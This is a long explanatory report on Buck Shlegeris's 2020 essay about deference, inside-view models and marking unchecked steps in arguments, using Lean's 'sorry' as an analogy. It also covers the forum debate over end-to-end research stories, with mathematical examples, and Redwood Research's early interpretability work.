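# Buck Shlegeris on deferring to others and building one's own models of AI risk

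## The 2020 post and its background

*Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* discusses how to hold beliefs that one has not fully checked. Buck Shlegeris published the essay on 28 May 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Many people in EA hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, a view called longtermism, and many of those people think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. The full case for that belief is long, and few people have time to work through it. Shlegeris asks when it is reasonable to act on such a case without checking all of it, and what habits would let members of a community trust its experts and still think for themselves.

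At the time, Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies how to ensure that AI systems far more capable than people pursue the goals their makers intend. He had previously been a software engineer, spending a year at PayPal and working as the first engineer at the start-up Triplebyte. At MIRI he split his time about equally between technical research, most of which MIRI kept private, and recruitment and outreach. From 2021 he worked at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, whose record later tested some of the post's advice. His personal page listed him as Redwood's chief technology officer. He also helped manage a fund that makes grants for building up the EA movement.

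### The February workshop

The outreach work included a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which introduced people with technical backgrounds to the arguments about AI risk. Shlegeris handled intake, taught classes and led discussions. The workshops also included material meant to help participants reason better in general.

In November 2019 he answered questions from Forum readers in an "ask me anything" session titled *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. One reader asked what he would do if he didn't have his current job. Several of his answers were variations on AIRCS. He said he might open the workshops to people without technical training, or run a "Future Camp" where people would spend a few days thinking about longtermism and the timing of new technologies. He might also create a workshop about EA as a whole, where newer members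 could meet experienced ones and think harder about the movement's ideas.

The workshop he ran in February 2020 moved partly in this direction. Shlegeris describes it as similar to AIRCS but aimed at "more hardcore EAs", with less emphasis on computer scientists and a culture closer to that of other longtermists than to MIRI's. He wrote the post to explain the philosophy behind the workshop's schedule. In the acknowledgements he calls it the workshop "I'm going to run", so he probably drafted some of the text before it took place. He also says there that many of the ideas came from conversations with people including Claire Zabel and Anna Salamon, who led the AIRCS workshops.

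The first of the post's two parts is about how individuals think. Shlegeris compares most arguments that people rely on to sketches of mathematical proofs, and recommends that people keep track of the steps they have taken on faith. He would also like them to try, at least sometimes, to trace all the steps from their own work to the good outcome they hope for. The second part is about the EA community. He worries that newer members defer too much, partly because they seem to him less sceptical than the student group he belonged to at Stanford in 2015. He also worries about the opposite culture, in which people look foolish for believing something because someone they trust said it.

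Shlegeris writes that the post "isn't really insightful enough or well-argued enough" for the ground it covers, but he published it because that seemed better than leaving it unpublished. He left out most of the "I think"s he wanted to include and instead stated his confidence once, at the start. He is pretty confident that the ideas are a healthy way for him to think about EA questions, and he thinks it fairly likely that other people would find them useful. He is less sure that he has described changes that would greatly help the community, though he finds it plausible.

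His confidence in each claim fits the evidence he had. He could base the first claim on years of watching himself reason, but the last rested on his impressions of how EA had changed since his Stanford days, and he qualifies the main one with "if this is indeed true". The unqualified sentences in the second part make him sound more certain than he was. He ends the post by wishing he had better ideas about how to build a movement with the culture he describes.

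### Deference and inside views

In this report, deference means believing or doing something because a trusted person or group believes it, without having checked the reasons oneself. Someone who takes a prescribed medicine without reading the trials is deferring to a doctor. The EA Forum's topic page *Epistemic deference* uses a slightly wider definition, which also covers a person who has heard the experts' reasons and finds them unpersuasive but still moves towards the experts' conclusion.

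An undated note with the same title, *Epistemic deference*, distinguishes deference from "modesty", the policy of averaging the views of people around you, perhaps giving more weight to the better informed. Deference can be quite immodest, because a deferential person can pick a single expert and disregard everybody else. It also need not be blind, since the note lists ways to choose whom to trust, such as going through a random part of someone's argument in detail and looking at how their bets and predictions have turned out.

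An inside view, in the sense relevant to the post, is a belief someone holds because they themselves understand the reasons for it. An inside-view model is a connected set of such reasons, detailed enough that the person can tell which conclusions would have to change if one assumption were false.

Forecasters use "inside view" differently from Shlegeris. In their sense, a couple who estimate how long their new kitchen will take by listing the jobs and adding up the days are taking the inside view, and a couple who ask how long other people's kitchens took are taking the outside view. The forecasters' distinction is about the kind of evidence, details of the case or base rates, while Shlegeris's is about whose understanding the belief rests on. A couple who collect the figures for fifty kitchens themselves, and understand why those kitchens resemble theirs, have an inside view in his sense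 and an outside view in the forecasters' sense.

A person's own impression can differ from their overall belief, which also gives weight to what other people think. Shlegeris described a case of this in the 2019 session, when a reader asked what evidence would persuade him that further work on AI safety was unnecessary. One possibility was that someone had solved the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the intended goals. Shlegeris found it hard to imagine becoming "inside-view persuaded" of that, for the same reason he found it hard to imagine being persuaded that an operating system is secure. But he would stop working on the problem if enough people whose opinions he respected all thought it was solved. Agreement among Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who were then at OpenAI, would be enough.

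In that situation, his own impression might still be that he could not see why the solution worked, but his overall belief would be that it probably did, and he would act on that belief. The two are consistent because his impression reflects only the arguments he has examined and understood, while his overall belief also takes into account that four well-informed people agree. Their agreement would be stronger evidence because Christiano and the MIRI researchers had spent many hours arguing over whose research plans made sense.

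When people compare views, it helps to separate those they reached themselves from those they took from others. Another reader asked Shlegeris about an essay by Christiano on how AI might go wrong. He called it a reasonable description of what he expected if AI improved gradually, but added that his picture of that scenario came mostly from talking to Christiano, "so this isn't much independent evidence". Without that caveat, a reader might have thought the two men had reached the same view independently.

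### Acting on other people's judgement

The same session gives the fullest account of how much Shlegeris himself had relied on others. Before MIRI he was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. By 2017 it seemed mostly obvious to him that he should do something else, but he stayed at Triplebyte for a few more months because two prominent members of EA advised him to. In hindsight he thought the advice was an obvious mistake, and he still did not know why they had given it. Without knowing their reasons, he could not easily check whether those reasons applied to him, which is a common difficulty with deference.

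After he left, he studied machine learning and read a lot to decide whether MIRI's research directions were sound. By his own account, he did "a pretty bad job" of it. MIRI offered him a job, and Christiano offered him a one-month trial at OpenAI. He took the trial first, mainly to learn how Christiano and others there thought about AI safety. OpenAI did not offer him a permanent job, and he went to MIRI "without a strong inside view model of why their work made sense".

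He made the choice partly because Soares had impressed him with his thinking about computer science and physics, and Yudkowsky seemed very clever from his writing. Shlegeris also expected to be more useful at MIRI than elsewhere, because he knew functional programming, the style of programming MIRI used, and could help with recruiting. He used his own judgement about the people and about his own skills, but relied on Soares's and Yudkowsky's judgement about the research.

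Skill in physics is decent evidence that someone reasons well, but much weaker evidence that a particular programme of AI research will succeed, especially when other able people doubt it. Shlegeris knew of these doubts, and in his introduction to the session he asked how anyone should work in a field where at least half the "experts" will think their direction misguided. Two years into the job he still described MIRI's approach as one of the two main gambles of his career, the other being that alignment might matter a great deal within a couple of decades. He often thought that he should stop worrying about MIRI's directions and help as much as he could, but he also often thought that he should spend more time working out whether to do something else.

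On some subjects, Shlegeris trusted his own understanding over that of specialists. Academic philosophers, including William MacAskill, had criticised MIRI's unusual theories of rational choice, but Shlegeris had read the criticisms and was unpersuaded. He was more comfortable disagreeing with experts when he thought he understood their arguments and could point to particular mistakes, though he added that this was not obviously the right policy.

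The discussion that followed gives some reason for his caution, since one can follow every step of an expert's argument and still mistake the question it is meant to answer. Christiano had suggested that the two sides were mostly answering different questions. Shlegeris wondered whether this was too charitable to the philosophers, and asked whether they would really agree that nobody should build an AI that follows causal decision theory, the standard theory that one should pick the act that causes the best expected results. A commenter sympathetic to that theory replied that he would not build such an AI either, because philosophers mostly ask what makes a decision rational, whereas AI safety researchers ask what procedure to put into a machine. Another commenter argued with him at length about whether the questions were so separate. Even so, Shlegeris now had an answer from the other camp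 that he could not have got by rereading the criticisms.

Shlegeris also sometimes found arguments persuasive without reaching a settled view. He felt persuaded that AI would progress gradually when he talked to Christiano, and somewhat persuaded that it would advance in a sudden jump when he talked to many of his MIRI colleagues. He wrote that overall he felt "very confused".

### The first argument

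Shlegeris first encountered the case for AI safety research around 2010, before he went to university. As he reconstructs it in the 2020 post, the argument was roughly that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would be a big deal and that it wasn't clear how to pick a good goal for it to pursue, so it might be valuable for somebody to try to work that out.

Shlegeris was, in his own words, "instantly credulous" about the argument. But in the 2019 session he recalled some initial scepticism about MIRI, the organisation most closely associated with it. To an outsider, MIRI looked a little like a group of cranks. He came round because he and people whose judgement he respected found its ideas compelling.

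Ten years later, he was still convinced that the research was worth doing, and he did not want to criticise himself for a way of forming beliefs that had "empirically worked fine". His complaint was that he had not realised his argument was only a sketch. It did not address how quickly AI would improve, whether some other technology would transform the world first, or whether anybody could do useful safety research so early. Shlegeris thinks there are good answers to all of these questions, but at the time he had not noticed that he needed them.

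"Worked fine" is generous. In 2020 he could observe only that he still held the belief, after years spent largely among people who shared it and some time in a job that depended on it. No event had yet shown whether the argument was right. The belief's survival after he had seen the objections and thought about them counts for something, but one lasting belief is little evidence of how often quick acceptance works. Asked in 2019 how others might learn to think critically, he replied that his own judgement had once been mediocre and that he "did not reliably believe true things". Feeling alienated from society had made him question common beliefs more than most people do, but it had also made him weird in many ways, more of them bad than good as he tells it. In 2010 he could not tell whether accepting the AI argument was one of the good ways, because he did not know which of its steps he had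 left unchecked.

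## Arguments with marked gaps

Shlegeris compares his teenage argument for AI safety research to the sketch of a mathematical proof. A proof has to justify every step, while a sketch only indicates the kind of reason something might be true. For example, any whole number times the next one is even, and a sketch of the proof is that one of the two numbers must be even. A full proof would also explain why one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, and why an even number times any whole number is even. Those steps are easy to supply, but a sketch can look just as convincing when a missing step is false or hard to prove.

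Shlegeris thinks people are right to believe some things based on a sketch, or heuristic argument. He objects to mistaking a sketch for a proof, partly because people who do so reason worse with the argument. When he studies economics, maths or biology, he constantly tries to avoid thinking he understands an idea when he doesn't, because he then couldn't apply it. People who mistake a sketch for a proof may also repeat the argument in conversations where it is irrelevant, or fail to recognise a counterargument that should change their minds. They can also look like "an arrogant and careless fool" when they discuss the argument with others. Shlegeris says this happens often and reflects badly on EA, and that he is particularly guilty of it.

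Missing a counterargument seems the most serious of these problems, because a person who doesn't recognise a decisive objection could spend years on the wrong work. Someone who looks foolish at least has a chance to find out that something is wrong.

### How "sorry" works

To show how people could keep track of what they haven't checked, Shlegeris borrows a device from proof assistants, programs in which people write proofs so that a computer can check them. In one of these programs, Lean, a first attempt at the proof about even numbers could look like this:

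```lean
theorem product_even (n : Nat) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  have one_is_even : 2 ∣ n ∨ 2 ∣ n + 1 := sorry
  have if_first : 2 ∣ n → 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := sorry
  have if_next : 2 ∣ n + 1 → 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := sorry
  exact one_is_even.elim if_first if_next
```

The top line states the claim, that 2 divides *n*(*n* + 1). The next three lines state the steps: one of the two numbers is even, the product is even if the first number is, and the product is even if the second number is. Each step ends in "sorry", which tells Lean to accept it for now. The last line combines the steps. Lean accepts it, so the author knows the three steps would be enough if they were true, and can then replace each "sorry" with a real proof, perhaps after splitting the step into smaller ones. If the author had forgotten the third step, Lean would reject the proof, because nothing would cover the case where *n* is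 odd.

Lean warns the author whenever a proof uses "sorry", according to *Control flow* in the Mathlib Manual, the guide to Lean's main mathematics library. The warning matters because "sorry" can prove anything, including that 1 equals 2. A proof that looks complete can also have a gap if it relies on an earlier result that contains a "sorry". The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual describes a command that finds these indirect gaps too.

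### The AI safety argument with its gaps

The argument that convinced Shlegeris in 2010 had two stated premises. With the three assumptions that he later noticed, it looks like this:

1. Superintelligence would be a big deal.
2. It is unclear how to pick a good goal for a superintelligence.
3. AI will gain power suddenly. (*sorry*)
4. No other technology will transform the world first. (*sorry*)
5. People can do useful technical work before they know how anyone will build such an AI. (*sorry*)

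Therefore, technical research on AI safety is worth doing now.

The third step matters because, if progress is gradual, AI systems as capable as a few dozen people will exist before any system as capable as all of humanity. People might notice problems while the systems were still weak enough to correct. Shlegeris says only that extinction is "less clear" in that case, so someone who expects gradual progress could still accept the conclusion but would need a different explanation of the danger. The fourth step could fail if, for example, somebody first learned to scan a human brain and run it on a computer, or a government used new technology to make its rule permanent. If the fifth step is false, AI could be as dangerous as the argument implies, but research on it in 2010 could still have been a waste of time.

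A believer may also fill a gap by trusting someone else's judgment. Shlegeris's example is "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so". Bostrom is the philosopher whose 2014 book on superintelligence made the case for AI risk widely known. If a believer marks step 4 this way, she can stay as confident as before, but she now knows that she should reconsider if Bostrom changes his mind, if equally well-informed people disagree with him, or if she learns that she misread him. If she had thought of step 4 as her own conclusion, she might have heard that Bostrom had changed his mind without realizing that this was a reason to reconsider.

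### The five cruxes

Shlegeris had given a much fuller version of the argument in January 2020, in a talk to Stanford's EA club about his personal cruxes for working on AI safety. A crux is a claim that would change your conclusion if you changed your mind about it. He told the students that this was the argument that persuaded him, and not necessarily the one that should persuade them. The argument was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the kinds of intellectual work people do. It had five steps, and he estimated how likely each one was if the earlier ones were true.

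| Step | Confidence |
|---|---|
| AGI would be a big deal in a world like today's | 95% |
| AGI could well arrive within 50 years, before any other change as large | 60% |
| People can do good by thinking ahead about it | 70% |
| The builders of AGI would use a good solution if they had one | 70% |
| His own research is the useful kind | 50% |

Most of these steps contain further assumptions. Shlegeris pointed out that the first depends on price, since an AGI that cost $500,000 an hour to run would not change the world much, but one that cost $10 an hour would change it enormously. The fourth depends on how much more a safe AI costs to build than an unsafe one. He gave this step better than even odds if the safe AI cost only 10% more, and was much more worried about a world where it cost ten times as much.

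For the third step, Shlegeris had to answer the objection that problems usually solve themselves. For example, nobody needs to campaign for enough food on a spaceship to Mars, because the people on board won't want to starve. He replied that an operating system that must have no security flaws is far easier to build if its designers think about security from the start. He also thought researchers could already work on easier versions of the problem, such as how to do anything safe and useful with an infinitely fast computer. But he admitted that he couldn't name anyone who had usefully thought ahead about a technical problem in this way.

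The fifth step was largely a "sorry", because Shlegeris still relied mostly on Soares's judgement about research, as he had when he joined MIRI. The students had even less basis for judging that step, since he couldn't describe the work in detail.

The five figures multiply to about 14%, which Shlegeris noted was somewhat lower than his enthusiasm for his work. One possible reason is that the research could do good in ways outside the chain, for instance by building a field of researchers who would be ready when AGI was close. He also said that the third figure was not naturally a probability, because it concerned how much less useful early work is than later work. The 14% is therefore a poor estimate of how likely his work was to help, but a student could still have used the list to see which step to attack.

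### Gaps that nobody has marked

The comparison with Lean is weakest when a person doesn't know that a step is missing, because no error message alerts them to an assumption about AI that they've overlooked. When Lean can't process part of a proof, it can insert its own "sorry" and log an error, as Lean's *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry* explains.

Shlegeris described the difficulty two years later in *Taking pleasure in being wrong* (2022), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast. He compared understanding to eyesight, because people feel that they see the whole room in detail but see clearly only what they are looking at. Often he doesn't notice when he has reached the edge of what he knows about a subject, and feels that he knows how to do a problem when he is only copying a technique that someone once told him.

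His remedy is to look for very simple questions that he can't answer. One is whether you can buy an air conditioner that sits in a room with no exhaust. People who know some physics often say no, because the heat has to go somewhere. But the power cord connects the machine to the outside, and Shlegeris says one could use it to get heat out, though very slowly. Someone listing the assumptions behind the first answer would probably not have thought of the cord.

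His own two lists also have gaps. In the talk he asked whether the builders of AGI would use a good solution, but none of the three objections in his post four months later covers this. The post mentions sudden progress, which is not one of the talk's five cruxes. He had spent years on the question and still produced different lists, so a newcomer's list will probably have gaps too.

People can also stop paying attention to gaps they have marked. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a project to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, said in a 2025 Zulip Chat Archive discussion that he got hundreds of warnings whenever he built the project and had got used to it. Another user posted a short script that hides the warnings about "sorry".

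### One chain or many arguments

An ordinary "sorry" gives no indication of how doubtful the step is. In December 2023 some Lean users played with a version that carried a confidence score, and one of them suggested combining the scores into a single figure for a whole proof, as the Zulip Chat Archive (2023) records. If the steps of an argument are independent and it needs all of them, the way to combine their probabilities is to multiply them:

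*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If each of an argument's five steps has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 59% (0.9⁵), even though each step looks safe. An overlooked sixth step with a 50% chance would lower that to about 30%.

But this is the probability that one particular argument works, and its conclusion may be true for other reasons. If two arguments share no assumptions and each has a 59% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 83%. Shlegeris's own history fits this pattern. He said on Clearer Thinking that around 2010 he had been right to doubt the people who dismissed AI risk, but "quite wrong" in most of his specific beliefs about how AI would develop and why it might be dangerous. He still thought the risk was real when he said this, so he must have been relying largely on other arguments by then.

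In the post, Shlegeris adds that outside mathematics he often prefers to weigh many arguments instead of making "one complete calculation". He wants to know whether each argument is valid even if no decision depends on it. As a result, he often changes his mind about a single argument, while his larger beliefs change more slowly.

He refers here to a distinction that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person decides using a single model of the world, making a best guess for each part and accepting whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions, giving little weight to a very uncertain perspective even if it implies a large benefit.

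Karnofsky illustrates the difference with two charities, one that vaccinates children and one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. His sequence thinker halves the estimate for the vaccines twice, to account for possible errors and doubts about the organisation. He cuts the estimate for space research by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, which together divide it by 8,000. Space research still comes out ahead because the initial guess about the value of colonising space was enormous. The cluster thinker treats that calculation as one weak point in favour of space research, weighs it against expert opinion and the better track record of charities like the vaccine one, and chooses the vaccines.

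He thinks cluster thinking usually leads to better decisions, because one bad estimate can ruin a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson argued for cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, with ten propositions that he thought were each 50–80% likely. If the right figure for one of them were 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had forgotten an unlikely condition, his overall estimate would be far too high.

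But Karnofsky also thinks the world needs more sequence thinking. It exposes assumptions to criticism, and he finds it better for generating new ideas and understanding a subject deeply. He had resisted longtermists' views about global catastrophes because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic, but later concluded that people had researched the steps more thoroughly than he had realised. He therefore tries to explore a question with sequence thinking and make the final choice with cluster thinking. Marking the "sorrys" is part of exploring the question, and is compatible with Shlegeris's preference for weighing many arguments at the end.

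Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, commented on the post that this preference confused him. He wrote that weighing many arguments is also a calculation, and a complete one if you have weighed everything relevant. If Shlegeris was warning against conclusions that depend on only a few premises, Ngo disagreed. He thought the main advantage of the EA mindset was making people more willing to change careers because of a few fundamental premises, and that most AI safety researchers had, or should have, a few clear cruxes for being in the field.

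Ngo is right that weighing is a kind of calculation. Karnofsky's two thinkers consider the same factors but differ in how far they let one uncertain number determine the result. Ngo's point about careers also fits Shlegeris's talk, in which he said he would rethink his life plans if he learned AGI was more than 50 years away. So a single premise could change his career, even if most of his beliefs shifted gradually. This seems reasonable when the premise is necessary and the person has examined it well, but Hanson's ten propositions show how hard it can be to know that nothing is missing.

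### Gaps in conversation

Another commenter, Romeo Stevens, thought that "sorrys" could make public debate less risky. People who care about good reasoning feel pressure to show it when they argue in public, and those with a reputation have a lot to lose and little to gain. Stevens suggested that anyone should be free to decline a debate, or to admit that some of their beliefs are "cached sorries", stored answers they aren't ready to defend. They could also think about an objection without having to say whether it had changed their minds. He proposed giving this kind of debate a name, perhaps "Kid Gloves".

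The proposal would help with the missed counterarguments, since people may find it easier to admit a gap in an argument when they don't have to give up the conclusion immediately. But anyone losing a debate could avoid conceding by saying that the disputed belief had been a "sorry" all along, so the proposal would probably work better if people named their "sorrys" before the debate began.

Shlegeris makes a related distinction between two ways of listening to a talk. One is to learn the speaker's whole view well enough to predict their answers to questions they haven't addressed. He often does this with Christiano, because knowing what Christiano believes is useful even without knowing why he believes it. The other is to "scrap them for parts", judging each small argument separately and keeping the good ones. Shlegeris doesn't think anyone should always do one or the other, and learning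 a whole view takes time. If listeners adopt a view they have only learned to predict, they should mark it as a "sorry" with the speaker's name on it. A part they have checked can become a step in their own argument, though it may still depend on an assumption the speaker never mentioned.

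## Whether researchers need an end-to-end story

Shlegeris recommends that people choosing an AI safety research project sometimes backchain, which means reasoning backwards from the outcome they want to what they should do now. If this works, they have an end-to-end story, a step-by-step account of how their work leads to that outcome. He thinks that people whose work won't help much have often never tried to tell such a story.

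His example is a conversation with an AI safety researcher. Shlegeris asked how the researcher's project would make powerful AI systems easier to align if it went as well as possible. The researcher hadn't really thought about that, and Shlegeris believes this makes a person's work less useful.

The question is easy in some ways because it assumes the project succeeds. Someone who makes image-recognition software more reliable could answer that the same technique might keep a far more capable system from misbehaving in unfamiliar situations. That answer might be wrong, but the researcher could then look for reasons the technique wouldn't carry over, which someone with no answer couldn't do. Still, the project in the anecdote may have been a good one, since people sometimes find uses for research that the researchers never thought of. The longest argument in the comments was about how much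 a field should count on this.

### Following curiosity

Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer active in EA, thought his disagreement with Shlegeris went deeper than the anecdote suggested. Many academics, including many mathematicians, play with ideas that seem poorly understood because they want to understand them, and they usually couldn't connect this work to any improvement in the world. Kaufman accepted that AI safety could go wrong if researchers became absorbed in interesting problems that weren't useful. But he thought the best path for the field might also consist of productive, curiosity-driven research in which most projects looked unpromising from an end-to-end view, and most might even turn out to be useless.

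This could be a sensible way to run a field. If one project in twenty produces an idea that everybody needs, and nobody can tell in advance which one will, all twenty may be worth doing even though none of the researchers has a convincing story. This only works if the field can support the other nineteen and people recognise the useful idea when it appears. Kaufman gave no example from AI safety, and said he wasn't sure he was right.

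### Evidence from mathematics

Max Daniel, who had done mathematics himself, offered some historical examples. One was the ancient problem of squaring the circle, which is to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. It took about 2,000 years to settle. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square needs sides of length √π. Starting from a length of 1, a ruler and compass only let you add, subtract, multiply, divide and take square roots. Every length produced this way solves some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved the construction impossible by showing that π, and therefore √π, solves no such equation.

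Daniel worried that if everyone working on the problem had needed an end-to-end story, they might have kept thinking in terms of rulers and compasses and never developed modern number theory. Practising constructions would have looked like the most relevant work. He admitted that the algebra looks closely related in hindsight, but said people hadn't understood what kind of related work would help.

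The example gives a field good reason not to tie all its work to one problem. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because mathematicians developed much of the algebra to solve equations, and many of them knew what they wanted it for.

Daniel's other main example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. He claimed that someone whose main goal was to prove it would do badly to work only on things with an end-to-end story. He thought this was especially true of junior mathematicians, but also true of the person who eventually found the proof, except perhaps in the last stages. He cited the mathematician Terence Tao, who advises against devoting oneself to a single famous problem.

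Another commenter, Edo Arad, replied that Tao's reasons were about building skills and status, with little about how to solve problems. Daniel thought skills were part of solving problems, and compared them to the hammer a person should make before building a house. Arad preferred to start with a roadmap and learn along the way, ideally on smaller problems close to the real one. He compared this to practising climbing stairs in order to get better at climbing them.

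Shlegeris answered with the example of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. In 1986 Ken Ribet showed that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a type of equation that number theorists had studied for other reasons. Wiles saw that this might lead to a proof. He had an end-to-end story with one enormous gap, and he spent seven years filling it.

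Daniel agreed that Wiles had worked this way, but thought he was an exception whose strategy had struck other mathematicians as odd. He doubted that it would have worked if Wiles had begun as an undergraduate, or had lived 50 years earlier, when the necessary concepts didn't exist. Daniel suggested that a field may alternate between the two approaches. In the 19th century, direct attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem helped create algebraic number theory. Once those attempts stalled, it may have been better to develop the surrounding mathematics until new tools made another direct attempt worthwhile. He wasn't confident of the historical details, but thought the pattern was common.

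The timing argument seems right to me as far as Wiles is concerned: before Ribet's result, nobody could have told his story.

 

Six years after the exchange, mathematicians could compare it with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) shows that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no "sorry".

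The route to the proof fits Daniel's account of timing. Torres notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem decades later, and tried to learn the tools it might need. In the months before the proof, he worked on it more directly. He started from an argument that had settled a simpler version of the problem and looked for a way to adapt it to whole numbers.

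But Alpöge had little mastery of one area the proof relies on, and Claude supplied the technique. Mathematicians still had to develop the tools first, but with AI a person may no longer need to master them all before attacking a problem. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI.

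All these examples are also easier to judge than AI safety research. A mathematician who takes a roundabout route to a proof can check the proof, but nobody can yet run a similar check on a plan for aligning AI systems that don't exist. A safety researcher who takes a roundabout route may therefore not find out whether it led to anything useful.

### Direct attack in a young field

Kaufman thought trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis directly was a bad idea mainly because so many people had already failed. The first people to consider it had probably been right to try. Daniel accepted that this helped Shlegeris's case, because AI alignment was a young problem that few people had attacked directly. He added the example of the Weil conjectures, which André Weil posed in 1949. Mathematicians knew some of the key steps from the start and proved the conjectures within a few decades, developing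 a lot of widely useful theory on the way.

Daniel also suggested that direct attack might be the only good option in a field without established methods. Mathematicians can often rely on rules of thumb about which questions are worth studying, but alignment researchers had few such rules. However, his exceptions to the direct approach included problems where nobody could identify clear subproblems or tell how close they were to the final goal, and he named alignment as a possible case. Researchers who don't know how anyone will build powerful AI lack reliable rules of thumb, but their end-to-end stories are also likely to contain false steps. The field's youth is therefore a good reason for some people to try direct attacks, but a weaker reason for everyone to do so.

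Daniel called the two approaches "Planners vs. Hayekians". The second name refers to Friedrich Hayek, an economist who argued that central planners can't gather all the scattered knowledge an economy depends on. Arad illustrated the contrast with a castle whose builders know which tower top they want but don't know the materials or the rules of construction. Planners start with what could sit directly beneath the tower top, while Hayekians lay solid ground and add as many well-placed floors as they can. Arad thought that in alignment, Hayekians would build mathematical foundations for reasoning about AI, and planners would work on specific problems that were already visible.

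But a researcher can have a plan for laying foundations. Shlegeris gave two examples of people who choose their directions carefully, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares of MIRI, which had worked on basic theories of rational choice. Soares had chosen his research because he thought it was needed for alignment, though from outside it might look like the kind that Arad assigned to Hayekians.

### The weaker claim

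On 3 June 2020, Shlegeris explained that he had meant only that researchers need a story they find persuasive themselves, even if it persuades no one else. This was less demanding than some of his critics had supposed. In reply to Daniel, he said it was enough for researchers to have "an approach which they think might be useful". He also thought good plans included playing with exciting ideas and studying subjects on a hunch, which he often did himself.

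He thought it was much easier to pick an unusually important problem than an unusually effective research strategy. In most fields this is because few people try hard to do useful work, so anyone who does has an advantage. He found it more surprising that this would work in AI safety, where many people already want to be useful, but his impression was that those who chose problems for their importance were still noticeably more effective.

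The choice of problem matters more when problems differ widely in importance. If some are vastly more important than others, and people can tell which, everyone should work on those. If nobody can tell, people should choose problems that suit their skills. Shlegeris thought the differences between causes were large enough to outweigh personal fit, but that fit mattered most within a cause. On the Riemann hypothesis, he would probably have tried "some crazy plan" based on his own odd strengths and the field's blind spots. He didn't think this mattered much, because the important work in AI safety was less competitive and mathematically easier.

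These clarifications remove much of the conflict with Kaufman, whose curious researchers could often say why their subject might be useful. But Shlegeris also made the stronger claim that people without a clear end-to-end picture rarely did AI safety work that excited him. His reaction is hard to use as evidence, because someone who values such stories will probably be more excited by work that comes with one. He said he would love to see a high-quality investigation of historical examples, which would have been better evidence than the few cases each side thought of during the argument.

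Daniel clarified the remaining disagreement by imagining people who worked on transparency, the attempt to see how a machine-learning system reaches its outputs. He and Shlegeris would both be pessimistic about someone who had merely found the term on a list of research topics. But Daniel could be optimistic about someone who understood the arguments about AI risk and had decided to learn as much as possible about transparency because they expected it to help in many scenarios. Even if a junior researcher had a full story, he might advise them to postpone pursuing it and practise the skills it required, for example by working through a logic textbook if the story depended on mathematical logic. He expected Shlegeris to recommend this less often.

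### Interpretability at Redwood

Shlegeris soon faced a similar choice himself. In late 2021, Redwood Research decided to put much of its effort into interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, whose workings even their makers can't simply read off. Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt describe this decision in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation about Redwood's history that they recorded in mid-2025 and Redwood published in January 2026.

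Interpretability seemed promising, and Anthropic had shared some unpublished research on it. Christiano thought the plan was reasonable and suggested some directions. Shlegeris also considered himself unusually good at inventing mathematical concepts and thought the field would use that strength.

The team explored several approaches. One project traced a circuit in a language model, meaning a set of connected parts that together do a job. This circuit identifies the indirect object of a sentence, so that after "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" the model predicts "Anna". Shlegeris had encouraged the researchers to look for the biggest circuit anyone had found. He thinks the result helped the field, if only by showing that things wouldn't work as neatly as people hoped.

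Greenblatt studied how small language models, with two to four layers, predict whether the next word is "is" or "was", a behaviour that he hadn't chosen for being easy to explain. He rewrote each model as a sum of terms, some for the effects of individual words on the prediction and others for the effects of words in combination. He then read large amounts of web text to see what each term did. He found a great many small rules that added to or corrected one another, including one that gave more weight to some words if they were capitalised. He knew of no simple way to write them all down, or to reproduce their combined effect without training another model. Most of this work was never published.

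Shlegeris led work on causal scrubbing, a way to measure how good an explanation is. Any explanation of a model's behaviour implies that some of the activity inside the model doesn't matter for a particular prediction. Researchers can replace that activity with activity from the same model processing other text, and see how well the model still predicts. If the explanation is complete, the predictions should hardly change. If they get much worse, the explanation has left out something the model was using.

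The team applied the method to explanations that researchers had proposed over the years, and Shlegeris found the scores "pretty unimpressive". Many explanations that had seemed good accounted for less than the team had believed. Greenblatt describes how this can happen when a researcher changes one mechanism, sees the prediction change, and concludes that the mechanism explains the behaviour. The mechanism may be one of many, and perhaps a minor one. The experiment is sound, but it doesn't measure how much of the behaviour the mechanism accounts for.

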